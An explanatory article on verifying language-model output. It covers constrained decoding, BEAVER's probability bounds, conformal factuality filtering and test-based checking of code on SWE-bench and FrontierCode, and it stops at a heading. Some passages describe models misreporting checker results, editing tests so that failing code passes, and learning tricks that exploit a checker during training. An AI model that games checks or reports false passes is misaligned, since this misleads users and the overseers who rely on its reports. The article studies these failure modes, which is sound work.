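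Now suppose the model generates text without masking and the user discards every invalid output. A valid output beginning with A has probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and one beginning with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Valid outputs therefore have a total probability of 0.42, and 0.06/0.42, or about 14%, of them begin with A. This procedure samples from the model's own distribution restricted to valid strings. Masking makes outputs beginning with A about four times as common as they are in that distribution.

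This is consistent with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, because masking raises the probability of both kinds of valid output, from 0.06 to 0.6 for A and from 0.36 to 0.4 for B. But A gets most of the probability that masking takes away from invalid outputs. If the correct answer is the only valid output that begins with B, the model gives it 36% of the time when writing freely and 40% of the time with masking. Masking can still do much worse than discarding invalid outputs and trying again until one is valid, which would give the correct answer 86% of the time here.

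In this example, retrying until the output is valid would take an average of only 2.4 tries (1/0.42). For a strict format that the model rarely follows by itself, it could take thousands. If the model nearly always produces valid output without masking, masking barely changes the distribution.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case. A grammar allows only 17 five-digit binary strings, 00000 and the 16 that begin with 1. A model that chooses each digit at random should produce each string one time in 17, but with masking it produces 00000 half the time.

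The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model's output will be valid if it chooses that token. In the first example, this turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.06 and 0.36, which are in the right proportion. But calculating that chance exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and there are usually far too many. One method estimates the chance from earlier samples, but according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), it can take thousands of samples to start converging.

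Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to estimate the chance from the state of the parser, using 1,000 free completions for each grammar. With this correction, the output was four to five times closer to the target than the output of ordinary masking, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, and took at most 1.25 times as long. The correction only adjusts the probabilities of allowed tokens, so the output's form is still guaranteed. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself while the grammar constrains it.

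### Exploring the likeliest responses first

Masking suits rules that a parser can apply to unfinished text, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the mask. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how the unconstrained model behaves. Given one prompt and a deterministic checker, it computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the model's response passes. The bounds are sound, meaning the true probability always lies between them. The original version, summarised in the abstract of *Beaver*, required that if a response satisfies the property, every prefix of that response does too. The revised version works with any deterministic checker that reads complete responses.

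Like the verifiers for small networks, BEAVER uses branch and bound, but it divides the possible responses to one prompt instead of the possible inputs. It stores them in a *token trie*, a tree in which each branch adds one token. Each point in the tree is the beginning of a response, and its probability is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it. The *frontier* is the set of points where the tree currently ends. It contains finished responses that pass, finished responses that fail, and points that BEAVER has yet to explore or check.

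At each step, BEAVER takes the most likely unresolved point. If that point is a finished response, BEAVER runs the checker on it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs the model once (a *forward pass*) and adds a branch for each possible next token.

Suppose a wedding planner asks a model to suggest a dessert for a guest with a nut allergy, and a checker rejects any response containing a banned word, such as "marzipan" or "almonds".

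| Step | What BEAVER finds | Passing | Failing | Unresolved | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the prompt | "Sorbet" 0.8, "Marzipan" 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Run the model on "Sorbet" | Response ends 0.6, "with" 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Check "Sorbet" | Passes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Run the model on "Sorbet with" | "almonds" 0.1, "mint" 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

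BEAVER can reject a response as soon as "Marzipan" appears, because no later word can remove it. After three forward passes, responses with a total probability of 0.6 have passed, 0.3 have failed and 0.1 are unresolved. The lower bound is 0.6 if all the unresolved responses are counted as failing, and the upper bound is 0.7 if they are all counted as passing.

BEAVER normally stops when no partial response left to explore has a probability above a chosen tolerance, such as 0.001. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can reach the tolerance in fewer forward passes. Any such method has to explore every partial response with a probability above the tolerance. BEAVER explores only these, because it takes the most likely first and adding a token never makes a partial response more likely. The bounds are still sound if someone stops the program early.

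### Risky, safe and open prompts

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They called a prompt risky if the response has less than a 90% chance of passing the checker, and safe otherwise. BEAVER certifies a prompt as risky if the upper bound on this chance is below 0.9, and as safe if the lower bound is at least 0.9. Otherwise the prompt remains undecided. The dessert prompt would be certified as risky, since its upper bound is 0.7.

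The experiments covered three tasks:

- **Privacy.** The model completes a list of names and email addresses from the energy company Enron. A response fails if it contains any of 3,294 real addresses.
- **Secure code.** The model continues a program in C or C++. A response fails if the code matches any of 64 patterns for insecure code.
- **Toxicity.** The model finishes a sentence. A response fails if a classifier called Detoxify gives any part of it, counted from the start, a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

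Each task had 300 prompts, which combined a request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. The privacy task allowed responses of up to 16 tokens and 500 forward passes per prompt. The secure code and toxicity tasks allowed up to 32 tokens and 2,500 forward passes. A prompt in those two tasks took about two minutes, with 32 prompts running at once on one or two high-end graphics processors.

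The table gives the number of prompts that BEAVER certified as risky, certified as safe and left open.

| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
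| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Across the five models, BEAVER left 6% of the privacy prompts, 21% of the toxicity prompts and 46% of the secure-code prompts open.

With the same limit of 2,500 forward passes, BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts as a sampling-based method did. The ratio was 1.2 on secure code, and the two methods were about equal on privacy, although sampling needed 13 times as many forward passes there. The sampling method also had to produce bounds that are certain, so it could count only the exact probabilities of the different responses it had seen. Ordinary statistical sampling would have done much better, because 2,500 forward passes are enough for at least 78 responses of 32 tokens, and if half of them failed, the true failure rate would almost certainly be above 10%. BEAVER adds certainty about the bound,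 but people often don't need it to spot a model that fails this frequently.

BEAVER's bounds are certain, but they are less useful for rare failures. It explores the likeliest responses first, so rare ones tend to remain unresolved. For Qwen3-4B, the average gap between the bounds was about 0.22 on toxicity and 0.25 on secure code, which is far too wide to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from zero.

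### One prompt, one setting, one checker

BEAVER's bounds apply to one exact prompt, whereas a proof about an ACAS Xu network covers a whole range of inputs. If a word in the prompt changes, BEAVER has to be run again. To generalize to more prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treated their 300 toxicity prompts as a random sample. For Gemma, 281 of the 300 were risky, so they can claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the prompts they could have drawn are risky. This is an average-case guarantee about their mixture of requests and hostile instructions, and ordinary users' prompts may be very different.

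BEAVER also needs the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a service that hides those probabilities. The main results are for temperature 1. When Qwen3-4B always picked the most likely token instead, the number of risky secure-code prompts fell from 103 to 85, and none were left undecided. A company that deploys a model with different settings would need to verify it with those settings.

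Even with fixed settings, two runs on the same 300 prompts gave different verdicts for three to six of them because the server returned slightly different probabilities. The batch-size effect that Thinking Machines found may be the cause. BEAVER is deterministic, but its guarantees rely on the server's arithmetic, so a prompt close to the threshold can change category between runs.

Longer responses are the main obstacle to wider use. A typical chatbot answer is hundreds of tokens long, but even at 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10¹⁶⁵ possible responses. Most are so unlikely that BEAVER can ignore them individually, but together they can hold much of the probability. In a separate test of whether answers follow from a model's written reasoning, many refusals stayed unresolved because a model can phrase a refusal in so many ways that the probability of each phrasing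 falls below the tolerance. Lowering the tolerance resolves more prompts but takes much more computation. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the number of unresolved prompts from 176 to 99 and raised the average number of forward passes from about 220 to about 6,100.

Finally, any mistake in the checker's specification carries over to the bounds. The privacy checker counts any listed address as a leak, even if it belongs to someone other than the person named. The toxicity result depends partly on the classifier's threshold. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of prompts certified as risky for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201, although the model's responses were no less toxic.

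## Filtering claims to meet a chosen error rate

BEAVER works only when a program can check the output, but many answers consist of factual statements, such as dates and places, that no simple program can check. *Conformal factuality* deletes the statements most likely to be false from such answers, and the user chooses in advance how often an error may remain. It applies *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that uses past cases with known answers to give any model's predictions a chosen error rate.

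### From labelled answers to a threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto introduced the method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). It splits a response into short claims, scores each one for how likely it is to be true, deletes those that don't score above a threshold, and joins the rest into a new answer. They used GPT-4 for all the steps that needed a language model. The scoring method that worked best was to ask GPT-4 the same question five more times and count how many of the new answers supported the claim. A model that invents a date often invents a different one each time, so an invented date tends to score low.

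To set the threshold, someone first collects answers to a set of *calibration questions* and labels each claim in those answers as true or false.

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The hall is in Bath | 0.95 | true |
| It holds 200 guests | 0.80 | true |
| It dates from 1820 | 0.60 | false |
| It has a walled garden | 0.40 | true |

The lowest threshold that removes every false claim from an answer is called r. For this answer, r is 0.60, the score of its highest-scoring false claim. This threshold also removes the true claim about the garden, which is a drawback of the method. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible r because it needs no filtering.

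Each calibration question gives one value of r. For n questions and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest of these values, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. (Statisticians call this the k/n quantile.) With 99 questions and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.82, the answer about the venue keeps only the claim that the hall is in Bath.

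Filtering guarantees that, for a new question, all the retained claims are true with probability at least 1 − α. This standard is demanding because one false claim among twenty makes the whole answer count as wrong.

### Why the 90th value is enough

The new question has its own unknown r, and the filtered answer contains a false claim only if that r is above the threshold.

Assume that the new question and the 99 calibration questions are *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the 100 is equally likely. If no two values of r are equal, the new question's value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the values are ranked from smallest to largest. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, which has probability 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability.

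The guarantee holds for any model and any scores, provided the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions. Even random scores would give a valid guarantee, although the threshold would be so high that few claims survived. The quality of the model and the scorer affects only how much of the answer is left. Exchangeability fails if the new question comes from a harder topic than the calibration questions. Its r will then tend to rank near the top, and the chance that it falls in the first 90 places drops below 90%.

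Since k can't exceed n, the smallest error rate that n questions can support is 1/(n + 1). An error rate of one in a thousand therefore needs 999 labelled answers, compared with about 3,000 clean tests under the 3/n rule. The conformal method needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker and holds only on average over all possible calibration sets. With 99 independent questions and α = 0.1, the true success rate for one set typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 questions at a time and tested on another 25, and their measured rates had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

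The experiments used labelled GPT-4 answers to 50 questions from each of three collections. For short biographies, fewer than a third of the original answers were free of false claims, and deleting about half the claims raised this to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without false claims by about 15 percentage points. For competition mathematics, deleting a tenth of the claims raised it by about as much. Filtering should remove fewer claims from a current model that makes fewer mistakes.

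### An average over questions

*Coverage* is the share of cases in which a prediction holds. Conformal factuality guarantees *marginal coverage*, which is an average over all questions. *Conditional coverage* would mean meeting the 90% target for each question separately.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. Language models show a milder form of this problem. According to *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), filtered answers are substantially less likely to be correct when they concern under-represented subjects.

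No amount of calibration data fully solves this. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman about methods that predict an interval for a number. If such a method guarantees conditional coverage from a finite sample, with no assumptions about the data, its intervals must have infinite average length at almost every input that has no chance of recurring. An infinite interval always contains the right number but gives no information about it. In claim filtering, the equivalent is an answer with every claim removed.

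The calibration data can't rule out different outcomes at an input they don't contain. Prompts can recur, unlike exact measurements, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to text. But most prompts are too rare to appear in any calibration set, so the user faces much the same limitation.

Guaranteeing coverage only for large groups still makes the intervals very wide. Suppose the doctor wants 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the group is defined. Errors for 5% of the smallest such group would affect only 0.5% of all patients, so 99.5% coverage overall would be sufficient. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than this crude solution.

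*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) gives guarantees for groups chosen in advance by enforcing the error rate separately in each one. Each group then needs enough labelled answers of its own, at least nine for α = 0.1 by the formula above.

Another approach is to vary the threshold with the prompt. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict how strict the threshold should be for a given prompt, then calibrates the result on separate data. With a single threshold, texts by Mistral 7B about inventions met the standard more often than required, and those about landmarks less often. The adaptive threshold brought both close to the target, but its formal guarantee still holds only on average.

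Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, prove a guarantee that holds across chosen features of the prompt, such as its difficulty. They guarantee that at least one answer in a set of complete answers is correct, rather than filtering the claims within an answer, so the user still has to work out which one is correct.

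### Safe because empty

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as correct. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, the filter deleted everything GPT-4 had written about a Colombian high jumper. The final answer contained only a statement that the model was uncertain and a recommendation to use a search engine, which amounts to abstaining. If every answer consists of a single claim, the procedure becomes a rule for when to abstain, with a guaranteed limit on wrong answers.

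That limit is a percentage of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. Suppose the filter returns empty answers to 40 of 100 questions, and 10 of the other 60 answers contain a false claim. The system has met its 90% target, but only 50 of the 60 non-empty answers, or 83%, are free of false claims.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, examined how much useful content survives. They used three collections:

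- biographies of 601 people, each with the person's Wikipedia page as a reference
- 1,050 competition mathematics problems, with background knowledge written by OpenAI's gpt-5-nano
- 1,000 questions from Google users, with a passage containing the answer

The system received the reference text along with the question, a setup called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). The researchers tested 13 open-weight models with 135 million to 117 billion parameters, at targets from 75% to 95%.

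Besides the share of answers with no false claims, they measured the share of true claims that the filter kept, the share of answers that weren't empty, and the share that still contained enough correct information to answer the question. At the higher targets, the filter kept few of the true claims with every scoring method, and it often returned empty or uninformative answers. The reference text always contained the information needed to answer the question, so an empty answer was a failure of the system.

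Larger scorers were not reliably better. At a 95% target, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 preserved useful answers as well as the 32-billion-parameter version. On the biographies, much smaller *entailment models*, which judge only whether one text supports another, did at least as well as the language models. The best one, based on DeBERTa, has 184 million parameters.

Chen and colleagues put the saving in computation at more than 100 times, but their own estimates support that figure only for DeepSeek-R1, which is not among the 13 models. The other two language models in the estimates, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B, need about 29 and 67 times as much computation as DeBERTa for the same amount of text. On the mathematics problems, the language models kept more true claims than DeBERTa and left fewer answers empty. This may be because a biographical fact is usually stated on the Wikipedia page,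 while a step in a calculation rarely appears in a background text.

### When the model changes

The calibration answers must come from the same system that people will use. Chen and colleagues tested this by setting the threshold on GPT-4 answers labelled by Mohri and Hashimoto, then filtering answers written by Qwen3-4B. Although the questions came from the same collections, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially at high targets and most clearly in mathematics. Some entailment models still met the target but deleted many more true claims, and they too fell short when Llama-3.2-3B wrote the answers. A company that upgrades its model would therefore need to label new answers before relying on the guarantee again.

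A harsher test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the answers with plausible falsehoods written by gpt-5-nano. The share of fully correct answers fell sharply as the number of falsehoods rose, and in mathematics it fell quickly even at 10%. Some drop was to be expected, because the calibration answers contained no such falsehoods and so were not exchangeable with the altered ones. The size of the drop shows how poorly the scores separated true claims from convincing false ones.

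After falsehoods were added to the calibration answers, the system met its target again only if the share of falsehoods in those answers was at least as high as in the new answers. When the share was 25% in both, the system met its target but left far more answers empty. In practice, nobody knows in advance what share to use.

### Steps that lose their support

Deleting a claim from an argument, unlike deleting a fact from a biography, can remove a step that later ones depend on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that had to find p + q from four points on a straight line. The model wrote the slope as −3/2 from one pair of points and as −9/(p − 2) from another. It set the two equal and correctly found that p = 8, but made an arithmetic mistake in finding q. The ordinary filter removed the mistake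 and the step that introduced −9/(p − 2), but kept the next step, which used that expression. The remaining claims were true, so the answer met the guarantee, but a reader couldn't see where the expression came from.

*Coherent factuality* requires each claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. To enforce this, Rubin-Toles and colleagues had GPT-4o draw a graph of the dependencies between claims. Their filter removes a claim if anything it depends on is missing. They calibrate the threshold as before, but count an answer as a failure if any retained claim is false or unsupported. A poor graph doesn't invalidate the guarantee if people judge the filtered calibration answers directly, but it can make the filter remove more claims than necessary.

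On competition mathematics, the filtered answers met this stricter standard 90% of the time and kept close to 80% of their claims. But only 64% of the error-free answers at that setting contained the correct final result, because a filter can't replace a wrong result with the right one. The researchers also had the model complete the filtered answers, which lowered the error rate from 28% to about 11% with the coherent filter and about 17% with the ordinary one. The guarantee no longer applies to the completed answers, because the calibration didn't cover the text the model added.

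Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, report that the filter removes many more true claims at stricter settings, up to 60% when the allowed error rate is below 10%. The original method scores claims with a fixed formula based on how often each one recurs in repeated answers. Hittesdorf and colleagues instead train a scorer to keep as many true claims as possible, simulating the whole calibration procedure during training. The trained scorer kept up to 141% more true claims on mathematics problems and 61% more on a mixed set of reasoning questions. They use it with the ordinary filter and calibration, so the guarantee still applies.

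Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, replace faulty steps instead of only deleting them. On a set of physics questions, they report 91.7% scientific validity but only 50.1% accuracy, since a chain of valid steps may still not lead to the correct answer.

### Whose labels count as true

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the person or model that labelled the calibration answers would accept every claim in a new filtered answer. Treating this as a guarantee of correctness therefore requires trusting the labels. If a labeller accepts false claims, the values of r are too low and the threshold lets similar claims through, with no sign of the error in the calibration data. A labeller who is too strict mainly causes the filter to delete more claims.

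Mohri and Hashimoto did their own labelling because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by paid crowd workers. They checked facts with Google and counted subjective statements as true. Chen and colleagues used gpt-5-nano to label their much larger collections and compared it with two graduate students on 200 claims from biographies. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. By that measure, the model is as good a labeller as either student. But a 95% target is less precise than it sounds, because the students disagreed on more than a quarter of the claims, so whether a claim counts as true depends partly on who labels it.

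The guarantee also depends on the software that joins the retained claims into prose. This software is usually a language model, and it runs after the filter, so any false claim it adds stays in the output.

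## Using tools and test suites to check answers

An ordinary program can check some claims without a human labeller, by doing a calculation, looking up a fact or running code. Many language models now have access to such programs, known as *tools*, which include calculators, databases, interpreters (which run code) and test suites. The model writes a request in a fixed format, software outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. If the result is an error message or a failed test, the model can revise its answer and try again, and it may do this many times before the user sees anything.

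### Computing, checking and enforcing

A tool that computes an answer guarantees only the step it performs. If the wedding planner asks what dinner will cost for 137 guests at £48.50 each, the model can use a calculator to get £6,644.50, so nobody has to trust the model's arithmetic. But the model still chooses what to enter. If it types 173 guests, the calculator correctly returns £8,390.50 and the planner gets the wrong total.

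Suppose a planner wants a seating plan that keeps certain guests apart. Finding one may be hard, but a short program can check any plan the model proposes. If she gives the guest list and the rules directly to that program, the model can't affect the check by misreading them.

In both cases, the model receives the tool's result as more text and samples its reply the same way as before. It can ignore the result, write a different total, or tell the planner that a plan passed when it failed. A guarantee requires software outside the model to run the checker on the final answer and withhold any answer that fails. For code, the model must also be unable to edit the tests, since it could otherwise change them to make failing code pass.

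### The odds behind an accepted answer

Tests run a program on a limited number of inputs, so they usually let some wrong programs through. Let p be the chance that a proposal is correct, r the share of correct proposals that the checker accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. A proposal is correct and accepted with probability pr, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

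pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct proposals (r = 0.95) and 2% of wrong ones (f = 0.02), and a model gives it 10,000 proposals. If 10% of the proposals are correct (p = 0.1), the checker accepts 950 of the 1,000 correct ones and 180 of the 9,000 wrong ones, so about 84% of accepted answers are correct. If only 1% are correct (p = 0.01), it accepts 95 correct proposals and 198 wrong ones, so only about 32% of accepted answers are correct. A checker that catches 98% of mistakes can therefore pass mostly wrong answers when the task is hard for the model.

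Proving properties of code instead of testing it, and using checkers that have been proved sound, are attractive because they reduce f to zero or close to it.

The false acceptance rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using a larger test suite to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. The stronger model's accepted answers can still be more reliable, because it makes fewer mistakes. For example, if Vicuna solved 10% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 90%, and the tests accepted every correct program, then 88% of Vicuna's accepted programs and 97% of GPT-4o's would be correct.

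### Retrying until something passes

It is tempting to let the model keep trying until the checker accepts something. Each try is accepted with probability s = pr + (1 − p)f. Whichever try is the first to pass, the chance that it is correct is still pr/s, the same as for a single accepted answer. After up to N independent tries, the chance of having a correct answer is

(pr/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ),

which can never exceed pr/s. For the checker above and p = 0.01, the outcomes are as follows.

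| Tries allowed | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 97.1% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 17.4% | 74.3% |
| 100 | 30.8% | 64.1% | 5.1% |

Retrying makes it more likely that the user gets an answer, but two thirds of the answers are wrong at every stage.

Retrying makes accepted answers less reliable on a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose p is 0.5 for half the tasks and 0.01 for the other half. With one try each, nearly all the accepted answers come from the easy tasks, and 94% are correct. With unlimited tries, every hard task eventually yields an accepted answer too, and only 65% of accepted answers are correct.

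In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how much retrying helps when wrong programs can pass the tests. They generated 200 programs per HumanEval problem, awarded one point when the first program to pass was correct, and deducted between zero and eight points when it was wrong. Even ignoring the cost of computation, the best number of tries was often below ten. For some weak models, it was zero when the deduction exceeded one point. They also point out that a weak model can't catch up with a strong one by retrying if its accepted answers are right less often than the strong model's first attempts.

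Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models acting as judges. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The average ceiling on the share of accepted answers that were correct stayed at about 72%. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and the same change raised the ceiling from 57% to 64%.

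### Tests that rejected correct code

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of how well AI systems write software, and it relied entirely on tests to judge their answers. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and proposes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as correct if it passes a set of tests that the model doesn't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while the rest already pass and should continue to.

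OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark, three engineers to a task, and removing those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. Many faults survived. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit, published in February, of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

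- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, meaning that they required a particular way of writing the fix.
- 18.8% had tests that were too wide, meaning that they checked for behaviour the task description never mentioned.
- 5.1% had other faults.

In one task with narrow tests, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the description didn't mention, so a working fix that called the function anything else failed immediately. In another task, with wide tests, the original developers had fixed three bugs together, and the tests covered all three even though the description covered only one.

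The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because a strong model kept failing them, and such tasks are the most likely to have faulty tests. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full set. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models' training data did include information about the tasks. The projects are public, so their code and fixes can end up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model recalled the parameter from the project's later release notes in its written reasoning. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about the tasks. For at least some tasks, each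 could reproduce the original fix or details of the description word for word. This exposure helps more when tests are faulty, because a model that has memorized the original fix has also memorized the arbitrary details that the tests require. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

### Tests that accepted wrong code

The benchmark's tests also accept some incorrect patches. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the problem. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on passing patches from three AI coding tools, and 7.8% of those patches failed.

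They then had a language model write new tests to expose differences in behavior between the AI's patch and the human fix. The tests found a difference in 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are incorrect.

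One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Creating an ordinary point such as (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off caused a crash, with an error message saying that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The human fix corrected the faulty check. The AI's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which stopped the crash but also allowed coordinates that were actually imaginary. None of the benchmark's tests for that task used an imaginary coordinate.

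The study's figures imply that the tools' patches passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks. If the tests had accepted every correct patch, the false acceptance rate would be roughly 13%, far above the 2% in the earlier example. At that rate, with r = 0.95, fewer than half of the passing patches would be correct on tasks the model solves one time in ten.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked people who maintain three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half the AI patches that pass the tests. They rejected some patches for poor style, but others for breaking other code or failing to fix the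 reported problem. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would.

METR found little sign of tests rejecting good work. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which covered only tasks that a strong model kept failing. Most failed patches can be wrong even if the tests for some of the hardest tasks are unfair.

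### Grading what a maintainer would accept

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, judges AI-written code by whether a project's maintainer would accept it, not only by whether it passes tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The criteria include ordinary tests, limits on which files a patch may change, and a review of the code's quality by a language model. The grader also runs the AI's own tests on the original, broken code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there can't be detecting the bug.

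To reduce false acceptances, each task's author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution. To reduce false rejections, the author wrote a valid solution unlike the reference one and checked that it passed. When a solution differs only in details such as function names, a language model adapts the tests to fit. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI now recommends.

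Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 43% more blocking criteria than the first version, and failing any one of them sets the score to zero. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, the model should fix both. At the October launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%.

A richer specification brings back some of the uncertainty that tests avoid. In one task from the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that behaved exactly as required but failed a blocking criterion because it relied on an assumption that a later change to the program might break. Whether such code is "wrong" is a matter of judgement. The language models that adapt tests and review quality must also be trusted, so the verdict is no longer purely deterministic. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*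 labels that benchmark "Flawed", and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the version before 2.0 "Not enough info".

### Training on the checker's verdicts

Developers also use checkers to train models. In a simple version, the model generates many answers, a checker keeps those that pass, and the developers train the model to produce more answers like them. If a wrong answer passes, the procedure rewards it as much as a correct one.

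Suppose that before training, 10% of a model's answers are correct, and the checker accepts 95% of those. Another 1.8% are wrong but use a trick that always gets them accepted, and the checker rejects the remaining 88.2%. Its false acceptance rate is then 1.8/90, or 2%. Suppose also that each round of training reproduces exactly the mix of answers that passed in the round before. After one round, 84% of answers are correct and 16% use the trick. Every wrong answer now uses the trick, so the false acceptance rate is 100%. Because the trick passes slightly more often than correct answers do, it grows to a third of all answers after 20 rounds and 70% after 50, while the pass rate keeps rising.

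Real training is more complicated, but the example shows why a false acceptance rate measured before training may not apply afterwards. Stroebl and colleagues warn that wrong answers will enter the training data and that models may learn to exploit a checker's weaknesses instead of solving the task. They also note that they would have missed the errors they found if they had used the same tests to select programs and to grade them. Developers therefore need a second, stricter checker that is not used in training.

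Replacing the model also requires new measurements. Iyengar tested 19 *reward models*, which score answers, and found that with a fixed threshold, 16 of them passed more wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one. Setting a separate threshold for each Llama model removed the difference. That adjustment isn't possible with a test suite that only returns pass or fail.

### How long the loop takes

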